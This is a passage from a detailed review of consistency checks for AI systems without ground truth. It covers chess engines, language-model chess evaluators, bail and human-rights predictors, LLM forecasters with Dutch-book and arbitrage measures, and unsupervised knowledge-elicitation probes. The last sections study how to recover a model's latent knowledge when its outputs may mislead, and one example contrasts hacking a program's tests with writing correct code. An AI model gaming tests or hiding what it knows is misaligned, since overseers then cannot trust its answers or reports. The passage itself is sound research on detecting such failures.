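| 1,600 | 10.5% | 1.0% | 0.06% |
| 3,200 | 6.5% | 0.5% | 0.03% |

Searching eight times as many nodes (3,200 instead of 400) reduced the failures by a factor of only 3 to 6.6, depending on the threshold. On average, each doubling removed between 30% and 50% of the remaining failures.

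Fluri and colleagues name the rarity of failures as a limit of their method. The stronger the system, the more random inputs a tester needs to find one violation. They therefore also tried a genetic algorithm, which begins with 1,000 random boards and favours those whose scores change most when the board is turned by 180 degrees. It combines pairs of these boards by exchanging pieces, makes small random changes, and repeats the process for up to 20 generations. Both methods examined 50,000 boards, with Leela searching 1,600 nodes:

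| Difference in score | Random boards | Genetic algorithm (range of three runs) |
|---|---|---|
| More than 0.05 | 15.0% | 8.5–8.9% |
| More than 0.1 | 3.8% | 3.7–3.8% |
| More than 0.25 | 0.4% | 0.9–1.2% |
| More than 0.5 | 0.05% | 0.2–0.5% |
| More than 0.75 | 0.01% | 0.08–0.2% |

The researchers report up to nine times as many failures as random sampling found. This holds only for the largest differences, since random sampling found more of the small ones. The factor of nine is also imprecise, because 0.01% of 50,000 boards is only about five.

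Guided search is useful for finding severe errors, but it cannot show how often they occur in ordinary play. The algorithm searches for weak spots, and many of the boards it finds may be similar to each other and share the same weakness.

### What a violation means for a strong engine

A wrong score does not prove that the engine's code contains a mistake or that the engine would play badly.

Méndez, Benito Parejo and Núñez García (2023) tested Stockfish, the most widely used chess engine, on more than 40,000 positions and found violations of every relation they tried. Martin, Khelladi and colleagues (2025), in *Re-evaluating Metamorphic Testing of Chess Engines*, obtained the same results when they repeated the experiment, but questioned its set-up. Stockfish had searched only ten half-moves ahead, or five moves by each player, and many of the positions were random or came from chess puzzles.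 All four expert players whom Martin, Khelladi and colleagues interviewed considered ten half-moves too few.

Martin and colleagues then used 21,000 positions from real online games and a search of 20 half-moves. When they reflected the board from left to right, an average of 3.4% of the positions broke the relation, though the share depended on the tolerance. Hardly any of the scores differed by more than about a third of a pawn. In a separate sample of 200 realistic positions, the violations always stopped once the search was deep enough.

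They also found that one cause of the differences was the order in which Stockfish considers legal moves, which changes when the board is reflected. To save time, Stockfish skips continuations that look irrelevant given the scores found so far, so a different order can lead it to examine different continuations. The researchers changed the program to consider the moves of both positions in matching order. On random positions, this eliminated 95% of the differences between mirrored positions at a depth of ten half-moves, but only 10% at a depth of 20. Most of the remaining differences were negligible or occurred where one player was clearly winning.

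Martin and colleagues conclude that the violations are a feature of the search, not a bug, since forcing a matching order would slow Stockfish down without improving its play. This is compatible with Fluri and colleagues' claim that the scores are wrong, because the relations hold for a position's true value, which a limited search only estimates. A developer looking for coding mistakes may regard such a violation as a false alarm, but a player who relies on one of the two scores may still be misled.

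Engines of similar strength can also differ in consistency. Fluri and colleagues adjusted two versions of Stockfish to play about as well as Leela. The first evaluates positions with a neural network, while the second uses rules written by experts and searches about 50 times as many nodes. Evaluations of mirrored positions differed by more than 0.5 in 0.9% of cases for the first version and 0.2% for the second. The second version lost this advantage when limited to as little search as the first, so the extra search probably explains most of it.

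An engine can beat every human despite rare errors, because it only has to play better than its opponent over a whole game. Rare errors matter more if an opponent can look for them. Fluri and colleagues cite superhuman Go programs that lose to simple strategies designed to defeat them.

### Language models as chess evaluators

*Beyond Accuracy* (Hu, Cao and colleagues, 2025) applied similar relations to six language models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The models scored positions in hundredths of a pawn, and two scores counted as consistent if they differed by at most 300, roughly the value of a knight or bishop.

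No model was consistent on more than 10.6% of the pairs when each of 500 pawnless positions was paired with its 180-degree rotation. The models often misread the rotated board. They declined to score 1,367 rotated positions, and in 818 of these cases their responses stated that one player had more than one king, although all the positions were legal.

The models did better on three other changes: swapping the colours, reflecting the board from left to right, and describing the position in words instead of chess notation. Even so, the scores differed by more than 300 in 13% to 41% of the pairs that received two ordinary scores.

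The rotation results also show how missing answers can distort a comparison. The averages include only pairs for which a model gave two ordinary scores. GPT-5.1 had by far the largest average difference, 2,531, but it gave two such scores for 366 of the 500 pairs, while the other models did so for between 32 and 104. The other models often declined to answer or claimed a forced checkmate. Hu and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the outcome of every pair.

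Stockfish is strong enough to serve as an approximate oracle for these models. Excluding the rotation test, models whose scores were closer to Stockfish's were also more consistent, except that the top two were in reverse order. Five of the six answered without reasoning first, and all six are now about a year old, so current models may do better.

### Bail decisions

In law, a correct answer may be missing because people disagree or because nobody can observe the outcome. If a judge keeps a suspect in jail, nobody learns whether that person would have committed a crime if released.

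Fluri and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 the records of 1,560 suspects and asked whether each should be released on bail. The records came from data that the news organisation ProPublica had collected to investigate COMPAS, a program that estimates the risk of reoffending. For each suspect, the researchers created five worse records and five better ones by changing one or two details, such as the number of earlier crimes or whether the charge was a felony or a less serious misdemeanour. Age and sex stayed the same.

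The test checks that a worse criminal record never leads to a more favourable decision. Christakis and colleagues had used the same kind of relation, called monotonicity, to test simpler classifiers. The researchers asked about bail instead of the risk of reoffending because they thought it conceivable, though unlikely, that beyond some point an additional crime would make reoffending less likely, whereas rewarding a suspect for an additional crime would clearly be unfair. The relation is therefore based on a principle of justice, and testers do not need to know the right decision for a particular suspect.

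GPT-3.5 violated the relation for 78 suspects, or 5%. The paper's main text describes these as bail refusals that changed when the record got worse, but the detailed results show that most involved the answer "undecided". A "no" became a "yes" in only three cases, and a "yes" became a "no" in seven. When the researchers used a setting that makes the model's answers more random, the number of violations fell to 21, with one reversal in each direction.

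The model was much more consistent here than in the forecasting tests. Fluri and colleagues suggest this is because each record contains only a few details, so the model can apply a simple rule. Such a rule could still be bad, for example if it refused bail to everyone.

### Human-rights cases

The other legal test used an invariance relation. A small language model used the facts of European Court of Human Rights cases to predict whether a state had violated the European Convention on Human Rights. Its predictions matched the court's rulings in about 82% of cases. Rewording one fact without changing its meaning should not change the prediction.

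The researchers selected 500 cases and had GPT-3.5 write the paraphrases. When they paraphrased a randomly chosen fact, the model seldom changed its decision, and only when its original estimate had been close to 50%. They then looked inside the model to find the fact it gave the most weight and paraphrased that instead. This reversed half of the "no violation" decisions but only 7% of the "violation" decisions.

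Guided search was therefore much more effective than random changes here too, but it required access to the model's weights, which companies often do not provide. The lopsided result also suggests that the model strongly tended to predict violations.

The researchers checked the paraphrases by hand but acknowledge that some may have changed the meaning. In one sample, "the first applicant" became "the primary petitioner". The facts are the same, but the new wording is less typical of the court's documents, so the model may have reacted to an unfamiliar style. That would still be a weakness, though it might not affect cases written in the court's usual language.

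### Consistency of repeated and human judgments

Some language models change their verdict even when the question stays the same. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (2025), researchers asked models 20 times which side should win each dispute, using real cases on which the judges had disagreed. Claude 3.5 gave conflicting verdicts on 10.6% of the questions and Gemini 1.5 on 50.4%. Some violations in legal tests may therefore be due to chance.

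Human judges are not fully consistent either. According to *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026), most judges decided similar cases the same way between 60% and 80% of the time, while two judges agreed about half the time. These figures are not directly comparable with the 5% of suspects for whom GPT-3.5 was inconsistent. The bail records differed only in details the researchers had chosen, while the judges' cases may sometimes have differed in ways that justified different decisions.

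### Errors that pass unnoticed

Fluri and colleagues warn against fully trusting a future model just because it passes simple consistency checks. The model may still make consistent errors, such as misjudging a position and its mirror image in the same way.

Consistent errors can be common. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (Zhang, Gondara and Novikova, 2026) tested two families of language models on four sets of financial questions with known answers and found that 60% of the wrong answers were highly consistent. Nobody can calculate this share for a chess engine or a legal model without known answers.

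Precomputed tables give the exact result for chess positions with up to seven pieces, so a tester could count how many wrong scores pass the rotation test on those positions. The random boards that Fluri and colleagues used had eight pieces, so these tables don't cover them.

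## Forecasts of future events

A forecast can't be checked until the event happens or its deadline passes, whereas endgame tables give the true result of a simple chess position at once. The Good Judgment Project, a well-known forecasting tournament, settled only about 500 questions in four years, according to *The best forecasters agree with themselves*, a 2026 study by FutureSearch, which sells forecasting.

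Researchers can get results sooner by backtesting, in which a model forecasts events that have already happened but are too recent for its training data. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) shows how answers can leak into such tests. In 2021, nobody knew whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. If that question appears in a 2025 backtest, where the tester already has the answers, a model can deduce that the answer is "no", because she would have turned 100 only in 2026. Search engines can also leak answers. A search for "wuhan", limited to pages from before December 2018, prominently featured the city's virology institute, which became widely known only through the pandemic. Backtesting also can't be used for ten-year forecasts, because every current model's training data includes information about the past decade.

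Testers can check relations between forecasts without knowing the outcomes, and probability theory provides many exact relations to check. For example, a candidate cannot be more likely to win by five points than to win at all. These checks can also reveal errors that a single outcome cannot. If a forecaster gives an event a 70% chance and it does not happen, the forecast may still have been right. But if the forecaster also gives a 50% chance that the event will not happen, the two probabilities add up to 120%, so at least one of them is wrong.

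### The tests of 2023

Fluri and colleagues, who proposed consistency checks for superhuman models, tried four relations on forecasts by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4:

- Negation: the chance that women will hold over half the seats in the US Senate in 2035 and the chance that they will hold half or fewer must add up to 1.
- Paraphrase: rewording a question must not change the forecast.
- Monotonicity: forecasts of the men's 100-metre world record in 2025, 2028, 2032, 2036 and 2040 must never rise.
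- Bayes' rule: P(A given B) × P(B) must equal P(B given A) × P(A), because both are the probability that A and B both happen.

They scored each violation from 0 to 1 and called it strong if the score was above 0.2:

| Check | Sets of related questions | Strong violations, GPT-3.5 | Strong violations, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 175 | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Paraphrase | 104 | 30.8% | 12.5% |
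| Monotonicity | 50 | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Bayes' rule | 51 | 68.6% | 58.8% |

GPT-4 did much better than GPT-3.5 on every check except Bayes' rule. Fluri and colleagues suggest that complex relations may keep exposing errors after models have learned to satisfy simple ones. The scoring may also explain part of the difference between Bayes' rule and the other checks. For both negation and Bayes' rule, a score above 0.2 is a strong violation. The negation score is how far the probabilities of an event and its negation are from adding up to 1. The Bayes' rule score is the square root of the difference between P(A given B) × P(B) and P(B given A) × P(A), so a difference of just over 0.04 is enough. If P(A given B) is 0.6, P(B) is 0.3, and P(B given A) and P(A) are both 0.5, the products are 0.18 and 0.25, and the score is √0.07 ≈ 0.26.

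The researchers asked the same question four times without rewording it and concluded that random variation accounted for less than 20% of the strong violations.

They then tried to make the models more consistent by changing the prompt. The new prompt told a model to write down the opposite question first and answer both together:

| Model and prompt | Negation | Paraphrase | Bayes' rule |
|---|---|---|---|
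| GPT-4, original | 10.9% | 12.5% | 58.8% |
| GPT-4, opposite question first | 2.9% | 17.3% | 68.6% |
| GPT-3.5, original | 52.6% | 30.8% | 68.6% |
| GPT-3.5, opposite question first | 37.1% | 41.3% | 51.0% |

Both models became more consistent on negation and less consistent on paraphrase. GPT-4 got only slightly worse on paraphrase (18 sets of questions instead of 13) and Bayes' rule (35 instead of 30). Fluri and colleagues treat the result as weak evidence that better consistency on one check does not carry over to others. A second prompt, which told the models to put each question into a standard wording first, did not clearly improve results even on the paraphrase check.

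### Inconsistency as a guaranteed profit

The 2023 tests used a different formula for each check, so their scores are hard to compare or add together. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2025) replaced these formulas with a single measure, the profit a bettor could guarantee by betting against the forecasts.

Suppose a forecaster gives each of two parties a 60% chance of winning an election that one of them must win. A bettor who bets against both at those odds makes money whoever wins. If the odds never changed, the bettor could repeat the bets without limit, and every inconsistency, however small, would bring an infinite profit. The researchers therefore imagine a market in which each bet moves the price. A bettor who moves the price of an event from a to p earns log p − log a if the event happens and log(1 − p) − log(1 − a) if it does not.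 (The logarithms are natural ones, and a loss counts as a negative profit.)

For the negation check, let a be the forecast for an event and b the forecast for its opposite. The bettor moves the two prices to p and 1 − p, which add up to 1. The total profit is then:

- 2 log p − log a − log(1 − b) if the event happens
- 2 log(1 − p) − log(1 − a) − log b if it does not

The bettor guarantees the most by choosing the p that makes the two profits equal. Solving for p and substituting it back gives the violation score:

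V = −2 log(√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b))

If a and b add up to 1, the two square roots are a and 1 − a, their sum is 1, and V is 0. For forecasts of 0.5 and 0.6, the square roots are √0.20 = 0.447 and √0.30 = 0.548. They add up to 0.995, so V is about 0.01. For forecasts of 0.6 and 0.6, both roots are √0.24 = 0.490, their sum is 0.980, and V is about 0.04. Doubling the amount by which the forecasts' total exceeds 1, from 0.1 to 0.2, makes the guaranteed profit four times as large.

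The same error raises the score more when the forecasts are near 0 or 1. Forecasts of 0.89 and 0.01 add up to 0.9, so they also miss 1 by 0.1, but their score is 0.057, nearly six times the score for 0.5 and 0.6. The first forecast implies an 11% chance that the event will not happen, and the second puts that chance at 1%, a difference that would matter greatly to an insurer.

Paleka and his co-authors count a check as failed if its score is at least 0.01, roughly the score of the 0.5 and 0.6 example. Their second measure compares each violation with the random error of a forecaster who estimates every probability from 400 simulations of the world.

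### Ten checks on thousands of questions

The researchers applied ten relations. The last column shows how often o1-mini, one of OpenAI's first reasoning models, failed each of them on questions from prediction websites:

| Check | Requirement | Failures by o1-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 58% |
| Paraphrase | P(A) = P(A in other words) | 56% |
| Consequence | P(A) ≤ P(B) if A implies B | 27% |
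| And | P(A and B) is at most the smaller of P(A) and P(B), and at least P(A) + P(B) − 1 | 24% |
| Or | P(A or B) is at least the larger of P(A) and P(B), and at most P(A) + P(B) | 48% |
| And–or | P(A) + P(B) = P(A and B) + P(A or B) | 65% |
| But | P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B but not A) | 60% |
| Conditional | P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 41% |
| Chained conditional | P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B) = P(A, B and C) | 30% |
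| Expected evidence | P(A) = P(A given B) × P(B) + P(A given not B) × P(not B) | 47% |

One set of source questions contained 242 questions from the websites Metaculus and Manifold, all due to be settled between May and mid-August 2024. Another contained 1,000 questions about July and August 2024 that language models had written from news articles or adapted from other questions written that way. GPT-4o combined the source questions into groups that fitted each relation. A model also rated how relevant the questions were to each other, to avoid absurd combinations such as the value of SpaceX given the size of Sri Lanka's rice harvest.

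A faulty group would cause false positives, so another prompt told a model to reject groups that did not fit the relation. That prompt included an example of a plausible but false implication. If at least half the world's people live in Asia in 2050, Asia will not necessarily have at least 3 billion inhabitants, because the world's population could be below 6 billion.

Paleka and his co-authors tested eight models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and three sizes of Llama 3.1. They ran some of the models both with and without instructions to reason first. Each forecaster answered 5,000 groups of questions, except the expensive o1-preview, which answered 500. The researchers also wrote 900 questions about events up to 2028. Nobody can yet grade GPT-4o's forecasts for these events, but it failed the negation check 49% of the time and the conditional check 66% of the time on groups built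 from the questions.

### Consistency and accuracy

The questions about 2024 now have answers, so the researchers could also measure accuracy. They used the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.7 scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, and a forecaster that always answers 0.5 scores 0.25. The researchers excluded forecasters that did worse than 0.25, because including them would have made the link between consistency and accuracy look stronger.

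The table shows the correlation between a forecaster's average violation and its Brier score. A positive correlation means that less consistent forecasters tended to be less accurate.

| Check | Website questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Chained conditional | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| And | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Consequence | 0.51 | 0.21 |
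| But | 0.20 | 0.63 |
| And–or | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| Expected evidence | 0.20 | −0.11 |
| Or | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| All ten together | 0.62 | 0.49 |

With the second measure of violation, the correlations for all ten checks together were higher, at 0.85 and 0.66. But the comparison included only 14 forecasters for the website questions and 12 for the news questions, and several were the same model with different prompts. With so few forecasters, the −0.36 for negation could easily be due to chance, although the 0.92 for the conditional check is very unlikely to be, even as the highest of ten correlations.

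The news questions may also be a poor test of forecasting. Paleka and other researchers criticise such question sets, including this one, in their later paper on pitfalls. News reports mostly cover things that happened, and many questions written from them are too specific for anyone to have asked beforehand.

A more basic problem, according to Paleka and his co-authors, is that better models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate, so violations may indicate little beyond a model's general ability. For comparison, they correlated the Brier scores with error rates on college-level questions from MMLU, a general-knowledge exam for language models. The correlation was 0.55 for the website questions and 0.38 for the news questions, not far below the 0.62 and 0.49 for all ten checks together.

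Training a model to forecast better can also make it more consistent. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) rewarded a model only for predicting outcomes well, and its long-term forecasts also became much more consistent.

All these correlations compare whole forecasters. They can help a tester choose between two models, but they do not show that a particular forecast is less accurate if it breaks a relation.

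### Correcting forecasts with a single check

The bettor's final prices always satisfy the relation, so they can serve as corrected forecasts. If a model forecasts 0.5 for an event and 0.6 for its opposite, the bettor moves the prices to 0.45 and 0.55. Paleka and his co-authors built a program, ArbitrageForecaster, that generates the related questions, asks the model for a forecast on each, calculates the bettor's prices and returns the price for the original question.

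The corrected forecasts can still be inconsistent with each other. Suppose a model gives 0.5 for a question, 0.6 for a paraphrase and 0.7 for a paraphrase of the paraphrase. The program corrects the first forecast using the second, which gives about 0.55, and the second using the third, which gives about 0.65. The researchers therefore repeated the correction up to four times, each time starting from the corrected forecasts. Using all ten checks would have taken 49 calls to a language model per question for one round and 49⁴, or nearly 6 million, for four. They tried only three checks, with GPT-4o mini as the forecaster. The results for the news questions were:

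| Correction | Failures on the corrected check | Average violation, all ten checks | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.030 | 0.185 |
| Negation, one round | 43% → 33% | 0.036 | 0.204 |
| Negation, four rounds | 43% → 9% | 0.046 | 0.201 |
| Paraphrase, four rounds | 27% → 3% | 0.026 | 0.175 |
| Expected evidence, applied four times | 27% → 20% | 0.017 | 0.173 |

Every correction improved results on the check it used. But correcting for negation made the forecasts less accurate and raised the failure rate on the "and" check from 20% to 65%. Correcting for paraphrases or expected evidence made the forecasts slightly more accurate. The researchers conclude that the method does not reliably improve accuracy or results on other checks.

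A correction mixes the original forecast with the model's answers to other questions, so its effect depends on how accurate those answers are. Averaging the answers to two paraphrases may cancel some random error. If a model is worse at forecasting negated questions, mixing in those answers will make the forecast less accurate.

A forecaster can also satisfy many relations without knowing anything. Paleka and colleagues point out that a forecaster who always answers 50% passes the negation, paraphrase and expected-evidence checks. By the formulas in the table, this forecaster also passes "consequence", "and", "or" and "and–or", for a total of seven out of ten. It fails the conditional check because 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25, not 0.5, and it fails the chained conditional and "but" checks for similar reasons. The three checks it fails had the highest correlations with accuracy on the news questions.

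### Testing every implication at once

A set of forecasts can pass ten checks and still break some other rule of probability. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) proposes a test that covers all the rules, based on a theorem that Bruno de Finetti published in 1937. The theorem is that a set of probabilities obeys every rule of probability if and only if nobody can make a Dutch book against it, which is a combination of bets that makes a profit whatever happens. The test searches for the Dutch book with the largest guaranteed profit. If the largest guaranteed profit is zero, no further test of the same forecasts can find an inconsistency.

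*Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) applies this search to forecasts of share prices. Let pᵢ be the forecast for event i, and let Mᵢⱼ be 1 if event i happens in outcome j and 0 otherwise. A bettor stakes bᵢ on each event, where a negative stake is a bet against it. The profit in outcome j is the sum of bᵢ(Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ) over all events. A computer finds the stakes that maximize the lowest profit across the outcomes. In this version the odds stay fixed, and the sizes of the stakes may add up to at most 1, which keeps the profit finite.

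In one case, a model gave a probability of 0.4000 that a share's return would fall in one range, 0.3833 that it would fall in the next range up, and 0.8167 that it would fall in either, although the first two add up to only 0.7833. A bettor can stake a third on each of the two ranges and a third against the combined range. The payouts cancel in every outcome, and the bettor keeps (0.8167 − 0.7833)/3 = 0.011. This profit also measures how inconsistent the forecasts are, because the smallest adjustment that would make them consistent is to raise the first two by 0.011 and lower the third by 0.011.

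The researchers gave 15 models the previous 60 daily returns of a share and asked about the next day's return. They divided the possible returns into four ranges, which can be combined into 14 different events, and asked about each event in a separate session. They repeated this for 100 combinations of share and date in late 2025. The average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.002 for OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. Brier scores varied much less, from 0.197 to 0.216, but the two rankings of the models were similar, with a rank correlation of 0.91 (1 would mean identical rankings).

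This correlation is stronger than most of those for the ten checks, but it comes from one narrow kind of question. Some of the models may also have learned the share prices during training. A model that had memorized the outcomes would be both accurate and consistent, which would strengthen the correlation without any forecasting skill.

Andrews and Sarkar also varied the prompt for GPT-OSS-120B. When they asked about all 14 events in one prompt, the inconsistency almost disappeared. A tester who asks related questions together may therefore find a model consistent even though users who ask them separately would get conflicting answers. Averaging five answers to the same question helped only slightly, because the model gave the same answer all five times in 95% of cases. Irrelevant remarks could make the inconsistency about ten times as large. "I'm feeling really optimistic about this" and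 a user's uninformed guess of 70% were among the most harmful, and even a mention of that morning's coffee had a measurable effect.

### Plausibility instead of logic

The company FutureSearch tested nine forecasting agents on 1,430 yes-or-no questions. Each agent searched a frozen copy of the web, read dozens of pages per question and gave a probability. The company reports that the best agents rarely fail simple logical checks. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) likewise found that most models did very well on two such checks, one for mutually exclusive outcomes and one for chains in which each outcome implies the next.

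By contrast, *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) found inconsistencies when GPT-5.1 searched the web and forecast events and their opposites in separate queries. The two probabilities should total 1, but they typically missed by about 0.2 (the average squared error was 0.047). Faulty negations are unlikely to explain this, because a language model had screened the generated questions and people found no mistakes in the 50 approved negations they checked.

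FutureSearch looks for a broader kind of inconsistency. Suppose an agent gives an 8% chance that Russia will invade a European country other than Ukraine, and a 7% chance that it will invade Austria. These forecasts are compatible with the rules of probability, because 7 is less than 8, but together they imply that if Russia invades such a country, there is an 88% chance (7/8) that Austria will be among its targets. A sensible correction would raise the first figure a little and lower the second a lot.

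A language model reviews each agent's forecasts for such conflicts and revises them. FutureSearch measures inconsistency as the average size of these revisions in percentage points. The most accurate agent, based on Claude Opus 5, had the smallest average revision, at 0.96 points per question, and the least accurate, based on Claude Sonnet 5, had the largest, at 2.04 points. Across all nine agents, the rank correlation between this measure and accuracy was 0.85. The measure also found statistically significant differences between 26 of the 36 pairs of agents, compared with 22 for the Brier score.

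The measure is not based on a logical relation, and a large revision does not prove that the agent made an error. The review requires background knowledge, such as that an invasion of Austria is far-fetched, so the reviewing model acts partly as a second forecaster. An agent whose forecasts already resemble the reviewer's will need few changes and, if the reviewer is competent, will also tend to be accurate, even if consistency does not contribute to its accuracy. FutureSearch also has a commercial interest in the result, since the review is part of the forecasting system it sells.

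The revised forecasts had better Brier scores for all nine agents, but the gains were small, from 0.0003 to 0.0031, and statistically significant for only four. The least consistent agents generally gained the most. The company warns that Opus 5's training data was more recent than the other agents' and might have included some outcomes, although several tests found no sign of this.

### Which forecast to change

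As with any violation, a conflict between two forecasts does not show which one to correct. Yuan and colleagues give the example of a model that assigns a 40% chance to a candidate winning by at least one point and a 50% chance to the same candidate winning by at least five. The smallest change that removes the conflict sets both to 45%. If the true chances are 50% and 40%, both forecasts improve. If they are 40% and 30%, the first forecast was already right and the correction makes it less accurate.

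The researchers compared several ways of correcting GPT-5.1's forecasts on 1,587 questions. For each question, they generated its opposite and related questions that formed chains or, where possible, complete sets of alternatives:

| Correction | Change in Brier score | Change in violations, opposites and alternatives | Change in violations, chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest change that removes every conflict | −2.8% | −100% | −100% |
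| Language model without special training | +4.0% | −100% | −100% |
| Average of ten forecasts for each question | −6.6% | −42% | −53% |
| Language model trained for the task | −9.3% | −86% | −83% |

The untrained model removed every conflict but made the forecasts less accurate. Averaging ten forecasts, which uses no relations, improved accuracy more than either method that removed every conflict.

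The trained model did best, improving the Brier score by 9.3%. Besides the probabilities, it read the evidence and reasoning that GPT-5.1 had written for each forecast in the group. When the researchers trained it without that text, the improvement fell to 2.7%, about the same as from the smallest change that removes every conflict.

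## Training models to satisfy relations

After ArbitrageForecaster corrects a forecast for negation, the forecast passes the negation check because of the correction, so passing is no longer evidence of good forecasting. Developers face the same problem when they train a model to satisfy a relation. Such training is attractive because it needs no correct answers, which people often cannot supply. But many different sets of answers can satisfy the same relation, and training may produce a wrong one.

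### Looking for truth inside a network

A language model that learned to imitate human writing may repeat popular misconceptions even if it has also learned that they are false. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to recover such knowledge without any labelled answers. Their method, Contrast-Consistent Search, ignores the model's output and uses its activations, the numbers that the network computes on the way to an answer. It has four steps:

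1. Turn each yes-or-no question into two statements, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No".
2. Run the model on both statements and record the activations.
3. Subtract the average activations of all the "Yes" statements from each "Yes" statement, and do the same for "No". This removes the most obvious difference between the two groups, which is the last word.
4. Train a probe, a simple formula that converts the activations for a statement into a probability that the statement is true.

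The language model itself does not change. If the probe gives the two statements the probabilities p⁺ and p⁻, training minimises the average over all questions of:

L = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is a complement relation, and it is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe that always outputs 0.5 would satisfy it, so a second term is needed. The second term squares the smaller of the two probabilities, so it adds 0.25 for 0.5 and 0.5 but only 0.01 for 0.9 and 0.1. It would not be enough by itself either, because a probe that always outputs 0 would make it zero. The first term penalizes that probe, since it would be 1.

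Swapping "true" and "false" does not change the loss, so the researchers chose whichever reading gave more correct answers on the test questions. They also describe a way to choose without labels.

The researchers tested six models on ten sets of questions with two possible answers. With one model excluded because it had already trained on most of these sets, the probes averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for probes trained on correct labels. The researchers also put wrongly answered questions at the start of each prompt to mislead the models. Most models were unaffected, but UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's accuracy on that model did not fall.

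### Other properties that satisfy the same relation

Burns and colleagues expected that few features of a network other than truth would satisfy their relation. In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues proved that any yes-or-no property of the questions can satisfy the relation perfectly.

Take four statements and their opposites. One probe gives 1 to whatever is true. Another gives 1 to the statement if it is about an animal and to its opposite if it is not:

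| Statement | Truth probe (statement, opposite) | Animal probe (statement, opposite) | Loss for either probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cats are mammals | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 0 |
| Spiders are insects | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 0 |
| Paris is in France | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0 |
| Rome is in Spain | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0 |

Both probes have the lowest possible loss, but the animal probe is wrong about spiders and Paris. The same construction works for any property. Let h be 1 for questions that have the property and 0 for the rest, and let p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h. The two probabilities always add up to 1 and the smaller one is always 0, so both terms of the loss are 0.

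A second proof, for a slightly corrected version of the loss, covers probes that are less certain. If a probe gives 0.9 to a statement and 0.1 to its opposite, swapping the two numbers leaves the loss unchanged. Swapping them for selected questions can therefore turn a probe for truth into a probe for any other property with the same loss.

These proofs show that misleading probes exist, but not that training finds them. A simple probe may be unable to express most properties, and truth might be the easiest one to find. Farquhar and colleagues therefore ran experiments, mainly on Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model. In one, the probes were supposed to learn whether film reviews were positive or negative, but the researchers added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. Accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, no better than guessing, and many of the probes instead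 identified the added word every time.

A more realistic version added a sentence with the opinion of a character called Alice, and the probes learned to predict her opinion instead of the review's sentiment. In a third experiment, the prompt left out Alice's opinion of the text and showed only that she answers correctly except when a text is about a company, because she dislikes capitalism. Almost half the probes then gave her wrong answer for texts about companies, while remaining accurate on other topics.

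Negation consistency may also contribute little to the success of Contrast-Consistent Search. Principal component analysis, a standard technique that finds the direction in which data vary most, does not use this relation, yet it agreed with Contrast-Consistent Search more often than would be expected from their accuracies alone. Both methods seem to find the most prominent difference between the paired statements, which is sometimes a difference in truth.

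Adding more relations would probably exclude trivial properties such as the presence of the word "Banana". Farquhar and colleagues doubt that it would exclude the beliefs of a person the model can imitate, since those beliefs can be coherent but mistaken. A network that predicts text from the internet probably represents the beliefs of many political groups, cultures and famous people, and each set of beliefs could satisfy the relations about as well as the truth. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) instead groups similar activations and normalises each group separately to reduce the effect of distracting features.

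### Labels that predict each other

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, combined logical consistency with a second requirement. Their algorithm, Internal Coherence Maximization, looks for a set of labels in which the model can predict each label from all the others. It uses pretrained models, which have learned to predict text but have had no training as assistants. The score of a set of labels is:

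U = α · P − I

P is the sum of the log probabilities that the model assigns to each label given all the other labelled examples. I is the number of contradictions, and α sets their relative weight.

One of the paper's examples has four statements:

1. Lying is more harmless than honesty.
2. Honesty is more harmless than lying.
3. Hacking a program's tests is more harmless than writing correct code.
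4. Writing correct code is more harmless than hacking a program's tests.

The four statements can be labelled true or false in 16 ways. Statements 1 and 2 must logically have opposite labels, as must 3 and 4, which leaves four ways. Of these, the two that give honesty and correct code the same label are more predictable. The model's understanding of the word "harmless" then favours labelling both as more harmless. The relation excludes most of the possibilities, but the final choice depends on what the model has already learned.

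Trying every set of labels would take too long for a real dataset, so the algorithm starts with about eight random labels and adds or revises one at a time, removing any contradictions. It keeps a change that raises the score. Early in the search, it sometimes also keeps a change that lowers the score, to avoid getting stuck.

Wen and colleagues used the resulting labels to train Llama models on four tasks. The models had to check solutions to school maths problems, spot popular misconceptions, choose the more helpful and harmless of two replies, and guess which of two blog posts a man had written. The table gives their accuracy on separate test examples:

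| Task | Trained on reference labels | Trained on the algorithm's labels | Contrast-Consistent Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths solutions | 78.1% (correct labels) | 77.0% | 67.0% |
| Misconceptions | 92.0% (correct labels) | 90.9% | 63.0% |
| Better reply | 65.5% (one person's label per pair) | 68.0% | 53.0% |
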